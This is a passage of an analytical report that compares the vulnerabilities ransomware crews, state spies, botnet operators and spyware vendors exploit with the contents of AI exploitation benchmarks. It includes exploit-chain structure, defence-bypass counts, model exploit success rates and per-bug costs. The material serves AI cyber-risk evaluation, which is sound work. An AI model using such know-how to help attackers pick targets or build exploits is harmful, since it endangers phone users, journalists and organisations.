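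The attacker needs only one exploit because the aim is to access pictures and videos, not to control the whole phone. The victim may also have to help, since WhatsApp does not automatically download images from unknown senders and Google found no evidence that the attackers had a way around this. Google has not confirmed that anyone exploited the bug before it was patched, and it does not name a vendor. But attackers could exploit two confirmed zero-days of 2025 under the same conditions.

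Charrier and colleagues describe the bug as powerful and "quite shallow". An AI agent that could exploit bugs like this one might give a vendor a product to sell without completing a full exploit chain, so a poor result on full chains would not rule out the agent helping spyware vendors.

### How chains distort counts of CVEs

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes an iPhone exploit chain that uses six vulnerabilities. Two of them are alternative first steps for different versions of iOS, so an attack on one phone uses five. Three of the six were zero-days when attackers exploited them, and the other three already had patches. One of the zero-days has a 2026 CVE number, so a yearly count would probably put two in 2025 and one in 2026. These entries all describe one capability, because no single bug in the chain gives an attacker control of an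 iPhone.

Selecting CVEs by year can give arbitrary results, as the two Android chains show. All three bugs in the Arm chain have 2025 CVE numbers, but only one in the Qualcomm chain does. A list of CVEs from 2025 would give the Arm chain three times the weight of the Qualcomm chain, although both lead from the browser to the kernel.

CVE counts can also leave out steps, as with the SonicWall exploit. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits that make up five complete iPhone chains. Google first captured parts of the kit in February 2025, when a spyware vendor's customer was using it.

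| Purpose of the exploit | Exploits | With a CVE |
|---|---|---|
| First foothold in the browser | 5 | 4 |
| Bypassing pointer authentication | 5 | 0 |
| Escaping the sandbox | 2 | 1 |
| Gaining higher privileges | 6 | 4 |
| Bypassing kernel memory protection | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 23 | 12 |

Pointer authentication is Apple's check that nobody has tampered with the memory addresses a program relies on. None of the five exploits against it has a CVE, so a distribution built from CVEs would omit such exploits. Google's matching of exploits to CVEs is provisional, and a few more exploits may yet be matched. The kit currently appears as 12 CVEs, which is more than its number of working attacks on a phone but fewer than its number of individual exploits.

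Whether vendors have overtaken states also depends on whether we count zero-days or capabilities. If the vendors' 18 zero-days formed six chains of three, and each of the states' 15 was useful alone, the states would have more than twice as many capabilities. The real gap is probably smaller, because state groups also use chains and some vendor exploits work alone. Charrier and colleagues do not give the number of chains, so we cannot convert their zero-day counts into counts of capabilities.

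Counting capabilities instead of CVEs also changes the shares within a single vendor's distribution. Suppose a vendor has one chain that uses a browser bug, a graphics bug and a kernel bug, plus one image exploit that works alone. Image handling then makes up 25 percent of its CVEs but 50 percent of its capabilities. A reference distribution for spyware vendors should therefore record which bugs belong to the same chain and which step each one performs.

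This record would also help in judging uplift. A vendor that has lost only its sandbox escape could get its product working again with one new exploit, but a newcomer with only that exploit could not attack a phone. The newcomer would need an AI that succeeds at every step, which is less likely than success at any one step.

### Why memory corruption dominates on phones

A phone mostly accepts web pages, messages and media files from strangers. It has no login page for them to bypass and no settings page that passes their text to a command line. The programs that process this material have to be fast, and programmers often write them in languages such as C++, which leave much of the memory management to the programmer. Samsung's image library is one example. Mistakes in such code tend to corrupt memory. Kernels and graphics drivers share this weakness for the same reason, so later steps in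 an exploit chain usually involve memory corruption too.

Firewalls and VPN gateways also contain code of this kind, as the buffer overflows in Ivanti's gateway show. But they have web pages for administrators too, where a missing permission check or an unfiltered text field can give an attacker control of the device much more easily. Attackers have little reason to write a memory corruption exploit when a simpler bug is available. The difference in bug classes is therefore probably due more to the products than to the attackers' skill.

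Phone makers have responded with defences that make memory corruption harder to exploit. Ten of the 23 exploits in Coruna serve only to bypass two of Apple's defences. Claude Mythos Preview got its ExploitGym score with standard defences switched off, so the score leaves out much of what a spyware vendor's exploit writers have to do, even where the benchmark uses the kind of program that vendors attack.

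### Intellexa's record

Intellexa, the company behind the Predator spyware, is the best publicly documented vendor. The Hacker News (2025) reproduces a list of 15 zero-days that Google links to the company. Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified* compares this with the 70 zero-days that Google's analysts have documented since 2021, so Intellexa accounts for about 21 percent of them. Those 70 must be a small part of all known zero-days, since Google's yearly totals for 2023 to 2025 alone add up to 268.

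The first column of figures in the table below covers use-after-free bugs, an integer overflow (a calculation whose result is too large for the space reserved for it) and type confusion, where a program treats one kind of data as another. All three commonly lead to memory corruption.

| Component | Memory corruption | Other or unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Safari | 0 | 1 | 1 |
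| Android and iOS | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Graphics driver | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Memory corruption accounts for 10 of the 15 bugs on the list, or 67 percent. Two of the other five have labels that do not identify the error, so the true share could be as high as 80 percent. The list also includes a flaw in how Apple's software checked certificates, which shows that exploit chains can include simpler mistakes.

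Five of the 15 bugs are in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Intellexa has a custom framework for exploiting V8 flaws, so it can probably reuse much of its earlier work when it gets a new flaw. An AI model that found new V8 bugs but didn't exploit them might therefore help Intellexa more than a group starting from nothing.

The list is less useful for estimating what vendors exploit now. Five of its CVE numbers date from 2021, seven from 2023 and only two from 2025. Two thirds of its bugs are in browsers, which accounted for less than a tenth of all zero-days in 2025. It can include at most two of the 18 zero-days that Google attributed to vendors that year, and the other vendors may prefer different products.

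Intellexa may also have bought some of these exploits. In 2023, its spyware reached iPhones in Egypt through a chain of three zero-days. *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* (Lecigne, 2024) describes later attacks through Mongolian government websites. In those attacks, suspected Russian state hackers used the same exploits as Intellexa and another vendor, NSO Group, after patches were available. Google considers it possible that the hackers and vendors had a common supplier. If they did, a test of how much AI helps Intellexa write exploits would not measure how much it helps the supplier.

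Exploits are also only part of what Intellexa sells. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) uses leaked company files to show that Predator relies almost entirely on browser exploits, which work only if the victim's phone opens a malicious link. Sending a link is risky because a suspicious target can pass it to investigators. Intellexa therefore developed ways to open the link without a click, for example by inserting it into the victim's web traffic with an internet provider's help, or by showing the victim a malicious advertisement. These methods let the company offer something close to a "zero-click" attack, which requires no action from the victim, without finding more vulnerabilities. An attacker who used AI to write exploits would still need an internet provider's cooperation to insert links into web traffic.

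### Older bugs in vendors' attacks

Google's comparison of vendors and states covers only zero-days, but vendors' customers also exploit bugs that already have patches. When Google captured parts of Coruna in February 2025, the browser exploit used a flaw that Apple had fixed 13 months earlier.

In a more recent case, the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that NSO Group's Pegasus spyware had infected a Serbian student activist's iPhone in December 2025 and January 2026 through a zero-click attack on Apple's iMessage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone* (2026) reports that the researchers believe Apple had fixed the bug by iOS 18.4.1, released in April 2025. If so, the exploit was still useful about eight months after the patch.

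Two cases are too few to establish how often vendors use n-days, but they show that a vendor's zero-days alone are too narrow a reference distribution for judging whom its customers can spy on.

### What vendors hide and what Google sees

Public cases often reveal the spyware but not the vulnerability. Attackers delivered Candiru's spyware to devices at Al Jazeera through online advertisements. The Hacker News' *Citizen Lab Traces Zero-Click Candiru Spyware Infections at Al Jazeera* (2026) explains that each advertisement first sent the device's identity to a server, which returned attack code only if the device belonged to a target. The advertising networks therefore had nothing harmful to detect. The Citizen Lab recovered the spyware from one device but not the exploit that installed it, so the campaign adds no CVE to a count of exploited vulnerabilities.

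The same is true of an iPhone in Angola that Predator infected in 2024. Busola's *How Intellexa’s Predator Spyware Hacked an Angolan Journalist’s iPhone* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch story, reports that Amnesty International confirmed the infection but not how it happened. The phone ran an outdated version of iOS, so the attackers could have used either an old exploit or an unknown one. Its owner restarted it a few hours after the attack, which removed the spyware.

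Even confirmed infections are few. In September, Starks (2026) reported in *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* that the Serbian activist's Pegasus infection was the first of 2026 that the Citizen Lab had confirmed through forensic analysis. Yet investigators had already identified at least 14 people in Serbia whom attackers had targeted with advanced spyware that year. In October, the Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) added the rector of the University of Belgrade to the confirmed Pegasus victims.

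Google can study attacks on its own products most closely, which probably affects each product's share of the known zero-days. Eleven of Intellexa's 15 known zero-days are in Chrome or Android. The three in Apple's products all come from the one chain used in Egypt. But Predator's customers also attack iPhones, and Intellexa has probably needed other iPhone exploits since 2021, so Apple's 20 percent share of this list is probably too low. Google's coverage of its own products is also incomplete. Its analysts attributed 35 of the 72 known zero-days in Google products and other Android devices since mid-2014 to spyware vendors, and they called that a lower bound.

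## How far the four distributions overlap

Separate reference distributions for the four types of attacker are useful only if the distributions differ. There is a good argument that they mostly don't, because different types of attacker exploit the same products, reuse each other's exploits and trade access to victims.

Tenable's *Edge infrastructure under siege* makes this argument for edge devices. Tenable sells software that finds and ranks weaknesses in customers' networks, and the article promotes it. The company combined its own data with incident-response cases from SentinelOne, another security company, and sorted attackers into five categories: China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and financially motivated criminals. Twelve CVEs were exploited by attackers from more than one category. For example, a group linked to China exploited a zero-day in Palo Alto Networks' VPN software, and INC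 ransomware operators later exploited the same bug. Twenty-nine threat actors, from all five categories, targeted Fortinet's products.

Exploits can spread quickly among attackers once a bug is public. Just over three weeks after the SAP NetWeaver zero-day was disclosed, security companies had reported attacks by Chinese groups and three ransomware groups. By the end of the year, Condon and colleagues had linked the bug to nine threat actors and four ransomware groups. Attackers who start later still find targets because system owners patch slowly. In Tenable's data, the median time to fix a high-priority vulnerability was 146 days.

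Even expensive phone exploits spread from one type of attacker to another. A spyware vendor's customer used parts of the Coruna iPhone exploit kit months before summer 2025, when Google Threat Intelligence Group found a suspected Russian espionage group using the same exploits on hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, a financially motivated group operating from China had put the whole kit on fake finance websites to steal cryptocurrency. Google does not know how the kit spread, but suspects there is a market for second-hand exploits.

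Attackers pass on access to victims' networks even faster. Kutscher reports that the median time between a break-in and the hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group increasingly installs the second group's malware during the break-in.

The 22-second figure is weak evidence that attackers share vulnerabilities. It describes hand-offs between criminal groups, and in Kutscher's examples the first group gets in through malicious adverts or by tricking people, neither of which needs an exploit. If anything, these hand-offs are a reason to keep the distributions separate, because the group buying access needs different exploits from the group selling it.

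### What Tenable's convergence figures measure

Tenable's best-known figure, a "79% convergence", compares its own data with SentinelOne's, not state attackers' targets with criminals'. Of the 14 vendors in Tenable's set of exploited CVEs, 11 (79 percent) also appear in SentinelOne's cases, including all seven makers of edge products. This is good evidence that attackers in general target these vendors. But the figure could be the same even if spies attacked only Ivanti and criminals attacked only Fortinet, because both datasets could still include both companies.

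Tenable contrasts the 79 percent overlap in vendors with a 21 percent overlap in individual bugs (17 of 82 CVEs). However, the 79 percent is a share of the vendors in Tenable's dataset, while the 21 percent is a share of all the CVEs in either dataset. Tenable's dataset has 33 CVEs, so the 17 shared CVEs are 52 percent of it. Measured this way, the overlap is still higher for vendors than for bugs, but the gap is about half as wide.

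The 12 CVEs exploited by several kinds of attacker, 15 percent of the 82, are more relevant. However, Tenable counts each country as a separate kind of attacker, so some of the 12 may involve no criminals. Of the four cases it describes, one involves Russia and North Korea, another involves China and Iran, and a third involves a ransomware group and apparent spies whom nobody has linked to a country. Tenable also chose its 33 CVEs partly because many attackers used them, which makes sharing look more common than it is. The study has no separate categories for botnet operators or spyware vendors.

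Matching attackers to individual CVEs is also hard, even for investigators with access to the victim's network. In one of SentinelOne's cases, a Fortinet appliance had two known vulnerabilities, and investigators could not tell from the surviving logs how the attacker got in.

### VulnCheck's routinely targeted vulnerabilities

VulnCheck's *2025 Routinely Targeted Vulnerabilities* (2026) is a list of 50 bugs that could also seem to support the convergence argument. To qualify, a bug had to become public in 2025, attackers had to exploit it that year, and it had to meet one or more of these conditions:

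- at least 20 public exploits
- at least two attributions to state-sponsored or other named threat actors
- at least one attribution to a named ransomware family
- at least two instances of known botnet activity, including a named botnet

VulnCheck counts all unattributed activity in a category as one instance. Only one of the 50 bugs, React2Shell, met all four conditions, although CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025* (2026) reports that all of them did.

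Because these conditions favour bugs that many attackers use, the list cannot show how common sharing is among all exploited bugs. Eighteen of the 50 (36 percent) have a ransomware link and at least one named threat actor in VulnCheck's separate threat-actor count. Eighteen would be only about 4 percent of the 422 exploited CVEs with 2025 numbers that VulnCheck knew of. That percentage probably understates sharing, because nobody has publicly identified the attackers behind most of the 422.

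A more useful comparison is between the 18 and the 39 new CVEs that ransomware crews exploited in 2025. If all 18 are among the 39, named threat actors also exploited at least 46 percent of the crews' new bugs. This is the best evidence for the convergence argument, but it overstates how many bugs the crews share with spies, because VulnCheck's "threat actors" include some criminals and the same group can be counted as both a ransomware crew and a threat actor. For example, Condon and colleagues list Storm-2603, the group behind the Warlock ransomware attacks on SharePoint, as a China-linked threat actor.

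Botnet operators share much less with ransomware crews. Seven of the 50 bugs have known botnet activity, and of those only React2Shell and the WinRAR flaw also have a ransomware link. These two are about 9 percent of the 23 new botnet CVEs that VulnCheck counted. The true share is probably not much higher, because any other botnet bug with a named ransomware family should have qualified for the list. None of the 50 bugs is in a phone or browser, so the list is little help in judging the overlap with spyware vendors.

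*Quantifying 2026 Routinely Targeted Vulnerabilities (So Far)* (Condon, 2026) gives a similar list of 25 bugs, based on data up to May. Four of them (16 percent) are linked to ransomware and to at least two threat actors. This is lower than the 36 percent for 2025, but attributions for that list had a full year to accumulate.

### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between two reference distributions, $p$ and $q$, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares:

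$$d(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} |p(c) - q(c)|$$

The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share no category. A distance of 0.3 means that 30 percent of one attacker's exploitation would have to move to other categories to match the other's.

A single category can set a minimum distance between two distributions. Edge devices and security appliances account for just over half of the state espionage zero-days by Charrier and colleagues' count. If the shares in this category were 50 percent for state espionage groups and zero for spyware vendors, the vendors' shares in the other categories would have to exceed the states' by a total of 0.5, because each attacker's shares add up to 1. The absolute differences would then add up to at least 1, and the distance, which is half that sum, would be at least 0.5, however the other zero-days were distributed. Google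 does not publish the vendors' exact share for this category. If it contained one of their 18 zero-days and eight of the states' 15, the minimum would be 0.48.

The same formula gives these distances for other pairs:

| Attackers | What the distance compares | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Named threat actors and ransomware crews | Product types of new CVEs in 2025 | 0.31 |
| Ransomware crews and RondoDox | Product types, with routers and firewalls together | 0.48 |
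| Ransomware crews and RondoDox | Product types, with routers and firewalls apart | 0.94 |
| Intellexa and RondoDox | Bug classes | At least 0.63 |
| China and North Korea | Product types of zero-days in 2024 | 1.00 |

The distance of 0.31 comes from VulnCheck's counts of 52 CVEs for named threat actors, many of them state groups, and 39 for ransomware crews. Leaving out the five related Paragon driver bugs reduces it to 0.27. Much of the remaining distance could be chance, because two random samples of 52 and 39 bugs from the same distribution would be about 0.2 apart on average. These figures are therefore only weak evidence that the two kinds of attacker target different types of product.

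How similar RondoDox looks to ransomware crews depends on how the devices are categorized. Of the 13 bugs that ransomware crews probably used to get into the networks Mandiant investigated, six are in firewalls and VPN gateways. RondoDox has 50 entries with a known product, and 35 of them are for routers. Putting all of these devices in one "edge" category makes the attackers look fairly similar, but with separate categories they have almost nothing in common except a few bugs in server software. Separate categories are better for judging AI uplift, because an agent that can inject a command into a home router's settings page might fail against a corporate VPN gateway.

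Bug classes are harder to compare for spies and ransomware crews because nobody has published complete counts for either. Among VulnCheck's 50 bugs, 31 have at least two threat-actor attributions, and five of those (16 percent) have labels that identify memory corruption. Of the 27 bugs with ransomware links, at least three (11 percent) have such labels. The percentages are close partly because those three bugs are in both groups.

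### First use and later use

Much of the overlap in which bugs attackers exploit develops after a bug becomes public. In February 2026, Cisco's Talos research team reported that a group it calls UAT-8616 was exploiting a zero-day in Catalyst SD-WAN, Cisco's software for managing company networks. The same day, Cisco disclosed five more bugs in the product, none of which attackers had yet exploited. Someone then published an exploit that supposedly targeted the zero-day. According to Condon, it targeted three of the five other bugs, and by mid-May Talos had seen at least 10 clusters of attackers using it.

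A count by product would therefore show one attacker in February and at least 11 by May. A count by CVE would differ, because the public exploit did not use the first group's zero-day. The 10 clusters may also have needed very little skill, since they had a ready-made exploit, so the number of groups attacking a product does not show how many could have written the exploit, or how many would have gained from an AI that could.

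Different attackers sometimes start exploiting the same vulnerability before a patch exists, as in the overlapping attacks on WinRAR that Charrier and colleagues describe. Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen several spyware vendors and suspected state groups use DarkSword's iPhone exploits, some of them zero-days, in separate campaigns since November 2025.

Google's yearly counts don't show this kind of sharing. Its 2025 totals for spyware vendors, state groups and criminals add up to exactly the number of zero-days it attributed, so it apparently assigns each zero-day to only one type of attacker. The counts therefore make the attackers look more separate at first use than they are. They are still good evidence that spyware vendors and the spies who attack edge devices target different products, because sharing a few bugs would not close a gap of about one half.

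### Which attackers are close together

State espionage groups and ransomware crews overlap the most, because both attack corporate edge devices and business servers. They also exploit many of the same bugs, at least within a year of disclosure. The overlap is fairly certain for products and less certain for bug classes. They probably share fewer bugs when those bugs are first exploited, but too few zero-days have been attributed to measure the difference.

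The vulnerabilities that botnet operators exploit overlap little with those exploited by ransomware crews and spies. This is the most certain of the comparisons because RondoDox targets such a long list of home devices, but it depends on putting home routers and corporate firewalls in separate categories. Bugs in popular web software are the main exception, and the overlap could grow quickly if more operators mostly abandon home devices, as RondoDox did in January 2026. Criminals who want proxies also sometimes attack corporate equipment. In one of SentinelOne's cases, an intruder took over a SonicWall management console at an IT provider and used the provider's customers to disguise traffic, apparently for click fraud (faking visits to adverts).

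The vulnerabilities that spyware vendors exploit differ widely from those used by ransomware crews and botnet operators, in both products and bug classes. The exact size of this difference is uncertain because so many phone attacks go undetected, but detecting more of them would probably reveal more phone and browser bugs, which would widen it. Coruna spread to criminals who were stealing cryptocurrency from phones, not to a ransomware crew or botnet operator, so its spread is consistent with this difference.

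The distance between spyware vendors and state groups depends on the state. Vendors have little in common with the China-linked groups that attack firewalls, but more with a group that attacks phones or browsers. In Google's 2024 data, the Chinese and North Korean zero-days had no product type in common, so the distance between them was 1. The true distance is probably smaller, because each country had only five bugs. The data still suggest that two state espionage groups can differ more from each other than a typical state group differs from a ransomware crew.

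## What AI exploitation benchmarks contain

Researchers who build exploitation benchmarks choose bugs that they can reproduce and grade automatically. The published selection rules for five of the main benchmarks don't require that an attacker ever exploited the bug. So when a benchmark's mix of bugs resembles the mix one attacker exploits, that is mostly a by-product of other choices.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu and colleagues) consists of web applications. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller web benchmark that includes multi-step attacks and defended targets. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a far larger set of memory errors in open-source programs. Many of these errors reappear in *ExploitGym*, which has the same first author. *ExploitBench* covers only V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome.

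| Benchmark | Bugs | Software | Bug classes | What the agent gets | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 40 | Open-source web applications | Mixed | A running website, with or without a description of the bug | Any of eight kinds of damage |
| PACEbench | 17, in 32 tasks | Web applications | Injection, file upload and others | One or more running machines | Retrieving a secret string |
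| CyberGym | 1,507 | 188 projects in C and C++ | Memory errors | Source code and a description | An input that triggers the bug |
| ExploitGym | 898 | 520 bugs in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, 193 in the Linux kernel | Mostly memory errors | Source code, a description and a triggering input | Retrieving a secret string through the intended bug |
| ExploitBench | 41 | V8 | Mostly type confusion and compiler errors | Source code, a description and the patch | Up to 16 steps, ending with running the agent's own code |

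### Web applications

Zhu and colleagues took their 40 bugs, all with severity scores of at least 9 out of 10, from CVEs published over six weeks in 2024. Twelve are in content management systems, seven in AI applications and six in business management software. The other 15 are in web software such as monitoring tools and online shops.

Content management makes up 30 percent of CVE-Bench, close to the 33 percent in VulnCheck's pooled count for the first half of 2026. Both figures probably reflect how many WordPress plugin bugs have CVE numbers. But VulnCheck's count also includes edge devices and operating systems, and CVE-Bench has neither.

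Bug classes are harder to compare. For each CVE, Zhu and colleagues list what their own exploit achieved, such as gaining administrator rights or creating a file. Several kinds of programming error can lead to the same result, so the list does not show what share of the benchmark each bug class makes up.

Given five attempts at each bug, the best agents using GPT-4o exploited 13 percent without the public description and 25 percent with it. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so these scores are of little use for judging current models. An agent could also succeed by exploiting a bug that Zhu and colleagues did not intend. In one case, the intended bug was an SQL injection in a payroll program, but the agent logged in as administrator through an easier injection in the login form. A real attacker would do the same, but such successes make it harder to tell which bug classes an agent can exploit.

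Seven of PACEbench's 17 bugs are injections, four of them SQL injections. Another four let an attacker upload arbitrary files, and two are path traversals. None is labelled as memory corruption. Liu and colleagues took the bugs from public collections that people use to practise hacking. Of the bugs with a recorded pass rate, each had been solved by between 30 and 87 percent of human players.

The 32 tasks reuse these 17 bugs. In 17 tasks, the agent has to exploit a single bug on one machine. Seven tasks include several machines, some of which have no known vulnerability, and five require breaking into one machine to reach the next. In the last three, the target is behind a web application firewall, a program that filters suspicious web requests. One SQL injection bug appears in at least five tasks, while one code injection bug appears in only one, so a bug type's share of the tasks can differ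 from its share of the bugs.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, exploited seven of the 17 single bugs and scored 0.241 out of 1 overall. No model got past a web application firewall. Liu and colleagues concluded that current models "do not yet pose a generalized cyber offense threat". That conclusion was too general even in 2025, because the test covered 17 web bugs and no phones, home routers or corporate VPN gateways. By May 2026, newer models were exploiting much harder bugs in V8 and the Linux kernel.

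### Triggering a bug and exploiting it

CyberGym measures an earlier step than the other benchmarks, because the agent only has to trigger a bug, not take control of anything. The agent reads a program's source code and a short description of the bug, then writes an input to trigger it. Wang and colleagues compile the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program when it makes a memory error. The agent succeeds if its input crashes the unpatched version but not the patched one.

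The programs include FFmpeg, OpenSSL (an encryption library) and QEMU (which runs virtual machines). They are large, with a median of about 387,000 lines of code. Wang and colleagues can also vary how much they tell the agent. The task resembles a search for unknown bugs if the agent gets no description, and an attacker's work just after a fix comes out if it gets the patch.

Many crashes can't easily be turned into attacks. For instance, CyberGym includes null pointer dereferences, in which a program tries to use an empty memory address. These usually only stop the program.

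Wang and colleagues report a top CyberGym score of 22 percent, for GPT-5 on a sample of 300 tasks, but newer models have made this figure obsolete. When they built ExploitGym in 2026, they used Claude Opus 4.6 to write inputs that trigger the bugs because it had done so well on CyberGym. The same model then turned only 15 of ExploitGym's 898 bugs into working exploits. A high CyberGym score is therefore weak evidence that a model can write exploits. This matters because the developers of the Claude, Kimi and GLM models have all used CyberGym in their published safety or technical reports.

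Wang and colleagues justify CyberGym's focus on memory errors partly on the grounds that these make up more than 70 percent of high-severity vulnerabilities in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. These companies make browsers and operating systems, largely in C and C++, so the figure is good evidence about such products but poor evidence about firewalls or web applications. It also includes vulnerabilities that nobody attacked. Memory corruption accounted for about 35 percent of the zero-days that Google counted in 2025, and only 4 percent of the vulnerabilities on Trend Micro's list for the RondoDox botnet.

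### Why fuzzing archives supply so many tasks

An exploitation task is easiest to build when researchers have the program's source code, an old version that they can rebuild, and an automatic way to check the result. Fuzzing archives supply all three. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs until one makes it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source projects. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), another benchmark built from its archive, reports that the service had found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects by May 2025.

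For each bug, OSS-Fuzz stores the input that caused the crash and keeps testing the program with it until the developers have fixed the bug. CyberGym could then search the last day's code changes for the exact fix and rebuild the program as it was just before and just after that fix. Another project, ARVO, had already packaged many of these bugs in containers, and 1,368 of CyberGym's 1,507 bugs come from ARVO.

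Web applications have no comparable archive. Each CVE-Bench task took 5 to 24 hours to build, so at that rate one person working full-time would need about 4 to 18 years to build a web benchmark as large as CyberGym.

Fuzzing also affects which bug classes a benchmark contains. An authentication bypass does not normally crash a program. The program treats the attacker as a user who logged in correctly, so a sanitizer has nothing to detect. Command injection usually causes no memory error either. A fuzzing archive therefore probably has few of the bugs that matter most to botnet operators, or of the simple bugs that ransomware crews like to share.

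ExploitGym also has many bugs that no attacker would choose. Its V8 tasks come partly from a Google fuzzing system and partly from people who reported bugs by hand. Agents did better on the bugs that people reported, and Wang and colleagues think this is because those bugs are more often clearly exploitable. Some of the benchmark's 898 bugs may be impossible to exploit. An attacker can skip those, so ExploitGym's overall success rate probably understates how often a model would succeed with a bug that an attacker had picked.

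### ExploitGym's results by type of software

Wang and colleagues published these results in May 2026. Each model had one attempt of up to two hours at each task:

| Software | Tasks | Claude Mythos Preview, defences off | Claude Mythos Preview, defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | GPT-5.5, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 (21%) | 25 (5%) | 71 (14%) | 10 (2%) |
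| V8 | 185 | 38 (21%) | 17 (9%) | 27 (15%) | 3 (2%) |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 (6%) | 3 (2%) | 22 (11%) | 8 (4%) |
| Total | 898 | 157 (17%) | 45 (5%) | 120 (13%) | 21 (2%) |

With defences off, each of these two models succeeded at about the same rate on V8 tasks as on ordinary programs, although Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder. The raw success counts differ more, mainly because the benchmark has fewer V8 tasks.

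GPT-5.5 exploited almost twice as many kernel bugs as Claude Mythos Preview, although it did worse on the other kinds of target. Each model had one attempt per task, so some of this difference could be chance, but it shows that a model can be better overall and still do worse against a particular target. Ordinary programs make up 58 percent of ExploitGym, so they influence the total most.

Switching on standard defences eliminated 71 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's exploits and about 82 percent of GPT-5.5's. Wang and colleagues reran only the tasks that a model had already solved, so the success counts with defences on may be slightly too low. V8's defences include shuffled memory addresses and its own sandbox, which is meant to stop an attacker who has corrupted one JavaScript object from reaching the rest of the program's memory. With these defences on, Claude Mythos Preview still exploited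 17 of the 38 V8 bugs it had exploited without them, a much higher share than in ordinary programs.

The scoring rules lower the totals too. With defences off, Claude Mythos Preview retrieved the secret string in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210, but 69 and 90 of these successes did not count because the agent had exploited a different bug from the intended one. The agent had often found a more powerful flaw nearby. Excluding these successes makes sense for measuring how dangerous a particular bug is, but an attacker who only wants to get into the program does not care which bug works. For that attacker, the success rates that include them (25 and 23 percent) are better estimates than the rates that exclude them (17 and 13 percent).

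The two-hour time limit matters most for the best models. In a separate run with six hours per task, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, while Claude Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after two hours. A spyware vendor or state espionage group could let a model work for weeks, so the two-hour scores are a low estimate of what the model could do for them.

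### V8 with its defences on

ExploitBench keeps V8's standard defences on throughout and gives the agent the patch. The hardest part is turning a crash into control of the program:

| Model | Triggered the bug | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 of 41 | 18 of 41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 of 41 | 0 of 41 |

GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one bug when it used OpenAI's command-line tool. The tests date from May 2026, so models released later may do better.

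Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 44 percent of ExploitBench's V8 bugs, against 9 percent of ExploitGym's with defences on. The gap may be partly because ExploitBench supplies the patch and gives the agent three attempts, each with up to 300 rounds of thinking and acting. Another possible reason is that the benchmarks contain different bugs, with many of ExploitGym's coming from fuzzing. Nobody has measured how much each difference matters. Because the model's success rate varies about fivefold between two tests of the same JavaScript engine, neither rate reliably predicts its success against a whole browser.

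Cost would be a small obstacle for a spyware vendor with access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview. An attempt by the model cost $204 on average, so three attempts at each of the 41 bugs would cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each bug it exploited. By comparison, Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these bugs.

### Comparing the benchmarks with the four attackers

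In the table below, "near" means the benchmark includes the product types that account for at least half of an attacker's known exploitation, counted by CVE where possible. "Partial" means it includes those that account for a smaller share, or tests similar bugs in other products. "Absent" means there is almost no overlap.

| Benchmark | Ransomware crews | State espionage groups | Botnet operators | Commercial spyware vendors |
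|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Partial | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| PACEbench | Partial | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| CyberGym | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| ExploitGym | Absent | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| ExploitBench | Absent | Partial | Absent | Partial |

No benchmark's vulnerabilities closely resemble those that any of the four attackers exploited. For three of the attackers, this is mainly because no benchmark contains a corporate firewall, a VPN gateway or a home router.

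#### Ransomware crews

The web benchmarks include some of the bug classes that ransomware crews exploit. PACEbench's file upload and path traversal bugs resemble the flaws that crews exploited in SAP NetWeaver and SimpleHelp, and CVE-Bench has six bugs in business management software. But neither benchmark includes commercial products, which the crews mostly attack, or the flawed Windows drivers that they exploit.

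The other three benchmarks contain little that resembles these crews' attacks. CyberGym includes QEMU, but the virtualization software that ransomware crews usually attack is VMware's ESXi.

#### State espionage groups

CVE-Bench and PACEbench reasonably test whether a model could help a group like Earth Lamia, which attacks internet-facing servers, including ones that run the content management system Craft CMS, but they are a poor test for most other espionage groups. Only three of the 52 new CVEs that VulnCheck linked to named threat actors in 2025 were in its open-source category. CVE-Bench's large share of content management bugs is therefore closer to the pooled data for all attackers than to any espionage group's usual targets.

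ExploitGym and ExploitBench partly match what state attackers exploit, because both include browser vulnerabilities and some states exploit browsers. In 2024, Google found North Korean attackers exploiting zero-days in two products, one of which was Chrome. Neither benchmark includes vulnerabilities in firewalls, which some China-linked groups attack. CyberGym has many buffer overflows, the kind of bug that spies exploited in Ivanti's VPN gateway, but it tests whether agents can crash open-source programs, which is much easier than breaking into a closed-source gateway.

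#### Botnet operators

An agent attacking a website in CVE-Bench or PACEbench sends it web requests, much as RondoDox's operators send them to a router's settings page. PACEbench also has a high share of injection bugs, though only one of the 17 is labelled as command injection. Only three of the 54 entries in Trend Micro's list for RondoDox are in server software, so the botnet and the benchmarks mostly target different products. The benchmarks would better match the server-software exploits that the botnet's operators were using in January 2026.

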